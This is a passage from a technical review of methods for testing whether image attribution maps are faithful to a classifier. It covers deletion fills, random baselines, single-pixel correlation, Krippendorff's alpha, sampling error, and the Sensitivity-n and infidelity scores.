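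The repair also has a drawback. Like blur, it nearly restores an isolated pixel, because direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, but it turns the middle of a large gap into a smooth patch. Scattered maps may therefore do worse in MoRF order simply because the repair undoes their removals. The results also still disagree somewhat, which Rong and colleagues suggest may be legitimate, because one method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

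### Separating the order from the fill

A removal result depends on both the map's order and the fill, but the evaluator usually wants to learn about the order. Tomsett and colleagues found low agreement between tests of this kind. On photographs, changing the fill sometimes leaves the ranking of methods unchanged. Møller and colleagues tested three methods on a ConvNeXt with noise, zeros and blur as fills, and their own method, Ra-NEM, came first each time, followed by RISE and then integrated gradients. But Ra-NEM's lead over RISE was smaller with blur (0.063) than with zeros (0.199).

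Jia and colleagues found a much larger effect on wafer maps, small diagrams that show which chips on a silicon disc are defective. Attention rollout, which follows a vision transformer's attention weights from layer to layer, had a deletion score of 0.221 when they set pixels to zero and 0.693 when they blurred them. Grad-CAM on a ResNet rose only from 0.486 to 0.559, so their ranking reversed. The researchers suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves part of it visible. Zero marks the area outside the wafer in these diagrams, so it is a more sensible fill than in a photograph.

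In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff propose two ways to deal with this. The first is a score for how far a given fill takes images outside the range that the classifier can handle. Fills with similar scores tend to give similar rankings of attribution methods, so differences in the score explain part of the disagreement. The second is to subtract the area under the MoRF curve from the area under the LeRF curve, using the same fill for both. They call the difference symmetric relevance gain and report that it ranks methods consistently across 40 fills.

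If a fill lowers the class score by an extra 0.2 on average, whichever pixels the evaluator removes, the areas under the most-important-first and least-important-first curves both fall by 0.2, and their difference stays the same. The fill's effects cancel less exactly if they depend on the shape of the removed region, as they do when a map's top pixels form a solid block and its lowest-ranked pixels are scattered. They also need not cancel when the deletion area is subtracted from the insertion area, because one test fills with zeros and the other with blur.

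### Comparison with random orders

A deletion score of 0.5 means little by itself. Repeating the test with the pixels removed in random order shows what the score would be if the map contained no information, and it takes no more forward passes than testing one extra method.

Cohen and colleagues made this comparison on four networks. They put each test's areas on a common scale and measured the distance between the average attribution method and a random map. With pixel deletion, the distances ranged from 0.18 to 0.32. Replacing pixels with the mean colour gave 0.22 for a ResNet-50, but only 0.10 for VGG and 0.07 for AlexNet, where a random map was hard to tell from a real one. It gave 0.54 for a vision transformer, which again suggests that transformers tolerate altered images better. The distance ignores direction, so a large value could also mean that real maps did worse than random ones.

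Their alternative fills the top-ranked areas using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and prompts it with the name of the classifier's second most likely class. A map succeeds if the classifier then switches to that class. The distances from random rose to between 0.49 and 0.69 on the same four networks. A further weighting checks where the new evidence lies, but this is somewhat circular because it uses a map from the method under test.

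This test cannot show whether a single pixel matters. The generator handled isolated pixels badly, so Cohen and colleagues averaged the maps over 16 by 16 patches. The generator could also draw only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes well enough for the ResNet to classify them correctly. A switch to the second class shows that new content in those patches can change the prediction, which is weaker than showing that the original content produced the original prediction.

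On the wafer maps, Jia and colleagues compared four pairs of classifier and attribution method with random pixel orders, using a zero fill.

| Classifier and method | Deletion, map | Deletion, random | Insertion, map | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
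| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM scored close to random on all three networks, and on DenseNet its deletion score was worse than random. Attention rollout was far better than random on both tests. The comparison covers 198 images and one trained copy of each network. The ResNet's deletion scores had a standard deviation of about 0.27 across images, so their average has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The gap between 0.486 and 0.498 could therefore easily be due to chance.

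The failure comes from Grad-CAM rather than the ResNet, because RISE scored 0.091 on deletion with the same network. RISE has an advantage here because both it and the test set removed pixels to zero. But on photographs of industrial products, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on a ResNet, scoring 0.886 against 0.413.

Random pixels are an imperfect control for a coarse map because they differ from it in shape as well as position. Removing them leaves speckles, which can do more damage than a hole of the same size, so a Grad-CAM map could look no better than random even though it marks a useful area. A fairer control would have the same texture as the map under test. Jain and colleagues come close to this by comparing with LIME maps from other networks. Another option is the map of a different image, though this would probably have changed little for the ResNet on the wafers. In all nine examples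 that Jia and colleagues show, one per class, its Grad-CAM map was nearly the same blob in the upper left corner.

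## Testing a random sample of single pixels

To measure the effects of single pixels rather than a deletion curve, the evaluator restores each pixel before removing the next, then compares the effects with the attribution scores.

### One correlation per image

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) removed features, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated the falls with the relevance scores. Their features were columns of tabular data and patterns that a network had learned from handwritten digits. They did not use single pixels, and they warned that pixel explanations tend to be noisy and hard to analyse.

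Tomsett and colleagues applied the score to pixels. If *a*ᵢ is the attribution score of pixel *i* and *x*₋ᵢ is the image without that pixel, the single-pixel effect and the faithfulness score *F* are

$$\Delta_i=f(x)-f(x_{-i}),\qquad F(x)=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)^2}}.$$

This is the Pearson correlation within one image. It is 1 when the attributions rise in a straight line with the effects, about 0 when the two are unrelated, and −1 when the attributions fall in a straight line as the effects rise. Averaging it over many images gives a score for the attribution method.

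For the three maps in the four-feature example from Shanklin and colleagues, *F* would be 1, −0.10 and −0.36, which ranks the maps in the same order as infidelity does. Unlike infidelity, *F* does not depend on the scale of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

The test takes signs into account, so maps that report only magnitudes are at a disadvantage unless the evaluator compares them with the magnitudes of the effects.

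The score is still in use. The Quantus software library offers it as "Faithfulness Estimate", which *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies to tables. *DeepFaith* (2025) includes it among ten measures of faithfulness for ImageNet explanations. However, a study that reports a Faithfulness Estimate may not have removed single pixels. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) defines the score using the summed attributions of several pixels removed together.

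### The cost of testing every pixel

A full sweep removes each pixel once, with one forward pass per removal. This takes 1,024 passes for a CIFAR-10 image, 10.24 million for the 10,000 test images, and 50,176 for a single 224 by 224 image. Each image also needs one pass intact.

The effects depend on the classifier, the image, the class and the replacement rule, but not on the attribution map. The results of one sweep can therefore be used to test every attribution method, including future ones. At four bytes per number, the effects for the whole CIFAR-10 test set would fit in a file of about 41 megabytes, which other researchers could reuse. Deletion tests, by contrast, need new passes for every map, because each map produces its own sequence of altered images.

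Tomsett and colleagues tested 100 pixels per image because they thought a full sweep would take too much computation. This is a little surprising, because they also measured AOPC over 100 single-pixel steps, with 100 random orders as a baseline. If they ran the baseline as described, it took 10,000 passes per image, about ten times as many as a full sweep. Sampling was therefore probably unnecessary for CIFAR-10, though it is much harder to avoid with ImageNet photographs.

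### One hundred positions in 10,000 images

The experiment used one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods:

- Sensitivity analysis is the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues.
- Gradient × input multiplies each colour value by its gradient.
- Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, gives only zero or positive scores.
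- DeepSHAP is a fast approximation to Shapley values.

As a control, they added an edge detector, which uses the image but not the classifier. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or a random colour. For *F*, they drew 100 pixel positions at random and tested the same positions in all 10,000 test images.

The mean of *F* was close to zero for every method under both replacement rules. Edge detection always had the lowest mean, but the order of the other methods depended on the replacement colour. Frog photographs tended to score higher than photographs of other classes, so the mix of classes in a dataset also affects the mean.

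To test whether the methods ranked consistently across images, they used Krippendorff's α, a statistic borrowed from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater, with the ranking of the methods on that image as its ratings. α equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give about 0.

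| Test | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without it | Random colour, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F*, 100 pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 20 steps | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 steps | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 steps | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

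Researchers often regard α values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest here is 0.48. Including the edge detector often raises α because its rank varies less from image to image than the order of the real methods does.

With many images and no ties, α nearly equals the average rank correlation between the rankings from two images. A value of 0.04 therefore means that the ranking on one photograph barely predicts the ranking on another. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores do not reliably predict how faithful each method will be on future images.

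That conclusion is right for individual images but too pessimistic for averages. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory predicts the correlation between average rankings from two separate sets of *m* images:

$$\frac{m\alpha}{1+(m-1)\alpha}.$$

With α at 0.04, this gives a predicted correlation of 0.73 for 64 images and more than 0.99 for 10,000. A method can therefore have a stable lead on average even when the winner on any particular photograph is close to random. Gevaert and colleagues discard any test whose α is below 0.3 in a pilot study of 64 images. This threshold is sensible for judging single explanations but stricter than necessary for comparing dataset averages, since an α of 0.3 already gives a predicted correlation of 0.96 for 64 images.

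### The reversal between removal orders

The AOPC results depended heavily on the order of removal. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best if the mean colour replaced them, and DeepSHAP did best if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which ignores the classifier, did best, and gradient × input came last.

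Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information about the class. Second, gradient × input and DeepSHAP also give negative scores, so LeRF removes evidence against the class first. The network already assigned a probability above 0.99 to 59% of the test images, so the probability could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a probability of 0.8 or less, the signed methods in LeRF order did better than random removal.

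*F* agreed only weakly with AOPC. Across images, its correlation with MoRF scores ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for sensitivity analysis. Its correlation with LeRF scores ranged from −0.22 to −0.09. These small negative values also indicate weak agreement, because a low AOPC is good in LeRF order.

The study covers one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that these tests can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are.

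### Deterministic maps, random tests

Psychologists also ask whether a test gives the same result when repeated, which they call test–retest reliability. Tomsett and colleagues do not consider this because their attribution methods and network are deterministic.

That justifies ignoring changes in the maps, but the test itself has a random component. A different draw of 100 positions would have given each image a different *F*. Random replacement colours add more variation. Repeating the test with the mean colour would give identical scores, but only if the evaluator reused the original positions.

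The spread of scores across images therefore has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{observed }F)=\operatorname{Var}(\text{full-sweep }F)+\text{average sampling variance}.$$

Faithfulness may really differ between images, or the 100 pixels may happen to give too high a score for one image and too low a score for another. With only one draw of pixels, the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the images, which all use the same 100 positions, so an interval of 0.03 to 0.05 around an α of 0.04 does not reflect the uncertainty from the choice of positions.

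### The precision of 100 pixels

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* of an image's *N* pixels uniformly at random, without repeats. If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of *F* is about

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat F)\approx\frac{1-F^2}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

The second factor corrects for the finite number of pixels in the image and is zero when the sample includes all of them. When the true correlation is near zero, a sample of 100 pixels gives a standard error of about 0.10, or 0.095 after the correction for an image of 1,024 pixels. Even if the true correlation were zero in every image, about 5% of scores would fall outside the range from −0.19 to 0.19.

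A target error of 0.02 requires

$$n=\frac{N}{1+0.02^2(N-1)},$$

which is about 730 of 1,024 pixels or 2,400 of 50,176. On CIFAR-10, sampling at that precision saves less than a third of the passes, while on a 224 by 224 image it saves about 95%.

Comparisons between methods can be more precise than individual scores, because every map is tested on the same pixels. If two maps' attributions have a correlation of *c*, the difference between their *F* scores has a variance of about 2(1 − *c*)/*n* when both scores are near zero. With 100 pixels, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 for unrelated maps and 0.06 for maps with a correlation of 0.8, before the finite correction.

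Sampling error can also remove most of the agreement between images. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.05 on every CIFAR-10 image, and the two methods' maps are unrelated. A would rank first on every image in a full sweep, so α would be 1. With 100 sampled pixels and independent sampling errors, A would rank first on about 65% of images, and α would fall to about 0.08.

That is within the range that Tomsett and colleagues reported for *F*, so their values do not rule out a fairly consistent ranking obscured by noise. But sampling probably does not explain all of their findings, because AOPC does not use a random sample of pixels, and its α never exceeded 0.37 without the edge detector.

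### When a few pixels matter most

The formula works badly if most of an image's response comes from a few pixels. Suppose only 10 of 1,024 pixels affect the class score. The probability that a sample of 100 misses all of them is

$$\frac{\binom{1014}{100}}{\binom{1024}{100}}\approx0.36.$$

In another 39% of draws, the sample contains exactly one of the ten pixels, and the correlation then depends mainly on that pixel's attribution.

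If the sample misses all ten, every sampled effect is zero and *F* is undefined. In a real network the other effects would probably be tiny rather than zero, so *F* could still be computed, but it would reflect only those tiny effects. Klotz and colleagues describe a similar problem in satellite images, where a field of crops repeats the same evidence so often that removing a few pixels hardly changes the output. The numerator and denominator of the correlation both approach zero, so even a faithful map can get a misleading score.

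Such misses can also pull the average of *F* towards zero. If a map marks the ten pixels correctly and its other scores are small and unrelated to the effects, *F* will be near 1 when the sample contains any of the ten and near 0 otherwise. The average over many draws would be about 0.64, although a full sweep would give nearly 1.

A random sample of a given size is more likely to miss a few important pixels in a larger image, even when the standard error is small. If ten of 50,176 pixels are important, a sample of 2,400 misses all ten about 61% of the time. A sample needs about 13,000 pixels to include at least one of them 95% of the time.

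Large values in either the map or the effects do not by themselves spoil the standard error. The trouble comes when they occur at the same pixels. Near zero correlation, a more general approximation is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat F)\approx\frac1n\,\frac{\operatorname{E}[(a-\bar a)^2(\Delta-\bar\Delta)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(a)\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)}.$$

If the sizes of the scores and effects are unrelated, the fraction after 1/*n* equals 1. If instead the same 5% of pixels have all the nonzero scores and effects, equal in size but with unrelated signs, the fraction is 20. A sample of 100 is then only as precise as a sample of five would be in the first case, with a standard error of about 0.45. Something like this could happen along the edges of objects, where gradients and single-pixel effects may both be large.

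When a predicted probability is extremely close to 1, rounding can also erase the small differences between pixels, because standard 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Recording logits instead of probabilities avoids this.

### Random replacement colours

With a random replacement colour, the measured effect is the pixel's average effect over all colours plus noise from the colour drawn. The noise has nothing to do with the attribution map, so it weakens the correlation. If λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the average effects across pixels, and each pixel gets *R* random colours, then

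$$F_{\text{measured}}=\frac{F}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

When λ is 3 and there is one colour per pixel, the measured correlation is half its true value. Testing more pixels does not correct this, because every new pixel has the same kind of noise.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) use this formula to test predictions of how a model would change if retrained on part of its data. Their noise comes from the randomness of training, so they repeat each measurement at least twice, estimate the noise variance from the differences, and subtract it before computing the correlation. The noise ratio was 3.43 on CIFAR-10 but 0.19 and 0.39 on two text datasets, so guessing λ from another experiment is risky.

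Applied to pixels, this correction raises the question of whether to spend passes on more pixels or more colours. With a budget of *B* passes and a known λ, the corrected score has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{R+\lambda}{B}}$$

near zero correlation. One colour per pixel is therefore best for precision, and the evaluator needs second colours only for enough pixels to estimate λ.

The noise affects all the maps of one image by the same factor, so it does not change their expected order. But it shrinks the gaps between them, which makes those gaps easier for sampling error to hide.

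Tomsett and colleagues suggest that randomness in the colours may explain why α was often lower than with the mean colour. Without the edge detector, however, α for *F* rose from 0.04 to 0.09. The two rules also measure different effects, since replacing a greyish pixel with the mean colour changes it little, whereas a random colour usually changes it a lot.

### Where to test, and how many images to use

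Testing the same positions in every image is simple, but some of the resulting error does not average out across images. About 25 of 100 randomly drawn CIFAR-10 positions should fall in the central 16 by 16 square, with a typical range of 17 to 33. If 33 do, the test samples too many central pixels in every image, and the object is often in the centre. The network may also be more sensitive to some positions than to their neighbours, as in the checkerboard that Kim and colleagues found in ResNets.

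Even a small shared error matters when there are many images. If new pixel positions are drawn for each image, the sampling error in a mean over 10,000 images would be about 0.00095. If only 1% of the sampling variance were common to all images, that shared part would leave an error of about 0.0095, ten times as large. Within each image, all methods can still use the same positions, which keeps comparisons between them precise without extra computation.

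The best balance between images and pixels depends on the question. More images do nothing for someone who wants to judge a single explanation. For a dataset mean with fresh positions, let τ be the standard deviation of full-sweep *F* between images, and *c* the number of passes needed to produce the maps for one image. The most efficient number of pixels per image is then about

$$n=\frac{\sqrt{1+c}}{\tau}.$$

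If τ is 0.1 and the maps take almost no compute, this gives 10 pixels per image. With 10,100 passes, a test could cover 100 images with 100 pixels each, for a standard error of 0.014, or 918 images with 10 pixels each, for a standard error of 0.011. But 10 pixels would be too few if the effects are concentrated, since many images would produce undefined or meaningless correlations.

It is also worth testing more pixels per image when each map takes more computation. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, use 8,000 masks for each RISE map. With that many masks, the formula gives about 890 pixels. CIFAR-10 images have only 1,024, so one might as well test them all.

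Stratified sampling prevents the sampled positions from clustering by chance. An evaluator could divide a CIFAR-10 image into 64 squares of 4 by 4 pixels and draw one pixel at random from each. If the ten important pixels all lie in one square, this sample includes at least one of them 62% of the time, compared with 48% for 64 pixels drawn at random from the whole image. Stratifying does not help if the ten pixels lie in different squares.

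Another option is to test high-scoring pixels more often. Suppose each draw selects pixel *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. Giving that pixel a weight of 1/(*Np*ᵢ) in all the means, variances and covariances corrects for the uneven selection. The sample then still estimates the correlation over the whole image. Without the weights, the result mainly describes the high-scoring pixels.

If the probabilities follow the attributions alone, a pixel with a score of zero can never enter the sample, even if it matters greatly. A safer rule is

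$$p_i=\frac12\cdot\frac1N+\frac12\cdot\frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|},$$

which tests every pixel with some probability and keeps all the weights at or below 2.

This design is better at confirming a good map than at exposing a bad one. If half of the total attribution magnitude falls on the ten pixels that matter, 100 draws will almost certainly include some of them. If the map assigns them zero attribution, the draws miss all ten about 61% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary random sample. An evaluator comparing several methods could reduce the problem by averaging their maps in the formula, so that a pixel overlooked by one method can still get a high probability from another.

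### Estimating reliability from two batches

Repeating the random part of a test shows how much of the variation between images is real. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, did this for models that use ultrasound clips to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They replaced the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. From the resulting change in the prediction, they subtracted the change caused by doing the same to a control region of equal area.

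For each patient, they ran two independent batches of three draws, with new replacement pixels and a new control position every time. If *A* and *B* are the batch averages, then across patients

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)}{\operatorname{Var}\bigl((A+B)/2\bigr)}.$$

Real differences between patients appear in both batches and so contribute to the covariance, while noise from the draws does not because it is independent between batches. The three conditions gave reliabilities of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98. The 0.90 is slightly odd, because the reported correlations between batches, 0.92 to 0.96, imply reliabilities of at least 0.96 if the batches have equal variances, as the method assumes.

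These high values came from removing large regions, so they cannot be assumed to hold for single pixels. The same procedure can be used for single pixels without extra passes. Instead of drawing 100 pixels at once, an evaluator can draw two batches of 50 for each image, compute *F* for each batch, and apply the formula across images. If the full-sweep scores of 224 by 224 images have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability with 100 pixels would be about 0.5, so half of the observed variance would be sampling noise. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 900 pixels per image.

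High reliability does not guarantee that removing a feature measures its importance. In the same study, Han and Kim also tried replacing the ventricle in only the two frames where an expert had outlined it. This changed one model's prediction no more than replacing the control region did, presumably because the ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames. Replacing it in all 32 frames changed that model's prediction twice as much as replacing the control region did. Removing single pixels has the same weakness because the neighbouring pixels stay in place. A larger sample would only measure the small effects more precisely.

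### Later work on the same question

Sarpong and Commey cite the 2020 study as evidence that a method ranked highest by one test is often ranked lowest by another, but the study used only one network, which is too few to support "often". Their advice to use several tests and report the disagreements is still sound, and Tomsett and colleagues give much the same advice.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compares eight attribution methods on six models and four datasets, in both MoRF and LeRF order. The rankings differed between models and between datasets, but changed little between training stages of the same model. A ranking from one network may therefore not generalise to others.

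Gomez and Mouchère used Krippendorff's α to test whether different training would make the rankings more consistent. They trained ResNet-50s on five datasets, ranging from birds to human embryos, and compared 12 attribution methods. Training on partly masked or adversarially altered images, or with a loss that discourages overconfidence, significantly improved agreement in some combinations of method, test and dataset. These results, like those from Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet, may not apply to the original networks.

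Two of their tests resemble *F* but use patches instead of pixels. One blacks out a single patch at a time, and the other reveals a single patch in a blurred image. Their maps have 7 by 7 cells, so testing every patch takes only 49 altered images. This leaves no error from sampling positions, so a low α in such a test would have to come from something else.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, apply similar checks to maps that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. On a table of wine measurements, the average rank correlation between samples ranged from 0.14 for one test to 0.86 for another. This statistic is similar to α, so agreement is not always low, although these tests measured several properties besides faithfulness.

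They also reran the attribution methods with different random seeds as a test–retest check. Integrated gradients ranked the features in nearly the same order each time, with rank correlations of about 0.97. The correlation was about 0.12 for LIME and about 0.01 for a version of SHAP that samples feature combinations. Cosine similarity was around 0.95 for both LIME and SHAP, but their maps contain no negative scores, so it can be high even when the order of the features differs. An evaluator testing methods like these has to recompute the map as well as resample the pixels.

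## Testing random groups of pixels

When a test removes a single pixel, all its neighbours remain and can make up for the missing information. Deletion tests remove many pixels together, but only in the order the attribution map ranks them. An evaluator can avoid both limits by removing random groups of pixels and checking whether the map predicts which groups lower the class score most.

### Sensitivity-*n*, faithfulness correlation and infidelity

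Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-*n* in 2018 as a property that an attribution map either has or lacks. A map has it if, for every group of *n* features, the attribution scores add up to exactly the change in the model's output when an evaluator removes the group. According to Gevaert and colleagues, no attribution method achieves this for every *n*, so evaluators measure a correlation instead. For a random group *S* of *n* pixels,

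$$A_S=\sum_{i\in S}a_i,\qquad \Delta_S=f(x)-f(x_{-S}),\qquad \mathrm{Sens}_n=\operatorname{corr}_S(A_S,\Delta_S),$$

where *x*₋ₛ is the image without the group. The usual number of groups is 100 per image. The groups don't depend on the map, so the same 101 forward passes can serve every attribution method.

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed later, is the same calculation. As Shanklin and colleagues write it, the calculation draws groups of a fixed size, all equally likely, and correlates each group's summed attribution scores with the fall in the class score. If two papers report different results under the two names, the difference must come from settings such as the group size, the replacement colour or the number of draws.

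Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), measures squared error instead of correlation. Let *I* be an array that the evaluator subtracts from the image. The map's prediction, *I*ᵀ*a*, multiplies each attribution score by the amount subtracted at that place and adds the products. The version that Gevaert and colleagues use is

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\operatorname{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\beta\,I^{\top}a-\Delta_I\bigr)^2\Bigr],\qquad \Delta_I=f(x)-f(x-I),\qquad \beta=\frac{\operatorname{E}[I^{\top}a\,\Delta_I]}{\operatorname{E}[(I^{\top}a)^2]}.$$

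The factor β rescales the map to fit the observed changes as closely as possible, so scores that are ten times too large don't by themselves count against a method. Gevaert and colleagues average over 1,000 perturbations of two kinds. One kind blanks a random square, and the other replaces the whole image with random noise to test whether the map accounts for the difference between the picture and no picture.

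Putting β into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\operatorname{E}[\Delta_I^2]\,(1-r_0^2),$$

where *r*₀ is the correlation between prediction and change, computed without first subtracting their means. Scaled infidelity is therefore closer to the other two scores than it looks, but it has two odd properties. Because *r*₀ is squared, a map with every sign reversed gets the same score as the original, even though it presents all the evidence for the class as evidence against it. And because the first factor depends on the image, an average over many images gives most weight to those where the perturbations change the output most.

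Multiplying scores by the amount subtracted also suits some maps better than others. It makes sense for a gradient, which is a rate of change. But gradient × input already includes the pixel's value, so blanking a square multiplies by that value a second time unless the evaluator converts the map first. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by setting *I* to 1 inside the altered area and 0 elsewhere when computing the prediction, which then equals the sum of the scores in that area.

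### What a change with *n* means

When *n* is 1, every group is a single pixel, and 100 random groups are a random sample of 100 pixels. Sensitivity-1 is then the single-pixel correlation *F*.

Suppose the effects simply add, so that removing a group lowers the class score by the sum of its members' single-pixel effects. For a random group of *n* out of *N* pixels, the standard formula for sampling without replacement gives

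$$\operatorname{Cov}(A_S,\Delta_S)=\frac{n(N-n)}{N-1}\operatorname{Cov}(a,\Delta),$$

where the covariance on the right is over single pixels. The variances of *A*ₛ and Δₛ grow by the same factor. A correlation divides the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances, so the factor cancels, and

$$\mathrm{Sens}_n=F\quad\text{for every } n<N.$$

If the pixels' effects add, larger groups produce larger changes but the same correlation. If the correlation changes with group size *n* by more than sampling error, the effects don't add. Either the pixels interact in the classifier's use of the picture, or the classifier is responding to how strange the altered image looks. The test can't distinguish these cases, because in both a group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects. A constant correlation is weaker evidence that the effects do add, because the correlation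 would also stay the same if every group of 50 pixels lowered the class score by exactly twice the sum of the single effects.

A small example shows how much the test result can depend on *n*. An image has four pixels. The first two can replace each other, so the class score falls by 10 points only if both are missing. Removing the third lowers the score by 2 points, and removing the fourth lowers it by 1. The table compares two maps over all possible groups of each size.

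| Map | Scores | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 5, 5, 2, 1 | −0.80 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Single-pixel effects | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1.00 | −0.53 | −0.87 |

Neither map contains an error. The Shapley map credits the two interchangeable pixels with the 10 points, but those points are visible only when a group contains both pixels. At *n* = 1, the Shapley map looks worse than a random map.

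Changing the group size *n* changes what the test measures, so no value of *n* is neutral. Drawing more groups of the same size only makes the estimate more precise.

The case study on credit refusals by Shanklin and colleagues suggests one way to choose. They examine a procedure that picks the reasons to state in a notice by Shapley value, and show that a variant of faithfulness correlation ranks notices of the same length in exactly the same order. The variant draws groups of all sizes from *m* factors, giving each group *D* a probability proportional to

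$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}.$$

With these weights, the correlation in the four-pixel example is 0.80 for the Shapley map and 0.11 for the map of single-pixel effects. Evaluators therefore have a reason to mix group sizes in this way if they read a map as Shapley values, and to use *n* = 1 if they want to know what one faulty pixel would do.

### Segments instead of scattered pixels

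Gevaert and colleagues ran Sensitivity-*n* and infidelity alongside deletion, insertion and several other tests. Their 2022 preprint compares 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The 2024 journal version also gives the number of methods as 14 but lists 17, including XRAI, which scores regions, and two methods related to Grad-CAM. Two of the datasets have greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, three have colour images of 32 by 32, and three, including ImageNet, have colour images of 224 by 224.

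They also propose Seg-Sensitivity-*n*, which divides the image into segments, removes random groups of them, and correlates the fall in the output with the sum of the removed segments' scores. A segment's score is the average of its pixels' scores.

To see how stable each test was, they repeated it 100 times on the same 256 images with new random groups every time. For each image, the signal-to-noise ratio is

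$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where μ is the mean of the 100 results and σ their standard deviation. The ratio was higher for segments on every dataset, and the difference was much larger on the three with 224 by 224 images. A second measure, which divides the variance of the repeated results by the total variance over all images, also favoured segments.

### Does the number of possible groups matter?

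Gevaert and colleagues attribute the weakness of the pixel version to the number of possible groups, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels. They say that an estimate from 100 groups therefore gets exponentially worse as images get larger. An image has far fewer segments than pixels, so 100 groups of segments should give a more representative sample.

This explanation is doubtful because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not on the size of the population. A poll of 1,000 people, for example, is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. For a true correlation of ρ and *k* draws, the standard error is about (1 − ρ²)/√*k*, as it was for single pixels, regardless of the number of possible groups.

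Counting the possible groups also gives the wrong answer about precision in simple cases. An image with 100 segments has about 17 trillion groups of ten, so 100 draws cover practically none of them. A 224 by 224 image has only 50,176 groups of one pixel. If coverage determined precision, Sensitivity-1 on pixels would be far more stable than a segment test with *n* = 10.

Decker and colleagues prove a bound that supports the same conclusion. They combine the maps of several methods into a weighted average, choosing the weights that minimise infidelity on *m* random perturbations. The result falls short of the best possible weights by at most an amount proportional to 1/√*m*. The bound depends on the number of methods and on limits on the size of the perturbations and errors, but not on how many perturbations are possible.

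A small true correlation is a likelier cause of the low ratio. From the standard error above,

$$\mathrm{SNR}\approx\frac{k\,\rho^2}{(1-\rho^2)^2}.$$

With 100 draws, a correlation of 0.05 gives a ratio of about 0.25, while a correlation of 0.5 gives about 44. The standard deviations of the noise are similar, at 0.10 and 0.075, so almost all of the difference in the ratio comes from the mean.

The signal-to-noise ratio therefore depends on more than the test's precision. A worthless map has a true correlation of zero, so even a good test of it should have a ratio near zero. If the pixel correlation really is 0.05, an evaluator can reach a ratio of 44 without segments by drawing about 17,700 groups. That takes a lot of computation, but about a third as much as a full single-pixel sweep.

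As in the single-pixel test, a few dominant pixels can make the standard error much larger than the formula gives. A larger image could then give a worse estimate because important pixels are rarer in it, not because it has more possible groups.

### Why scattered pixels correlate weakly

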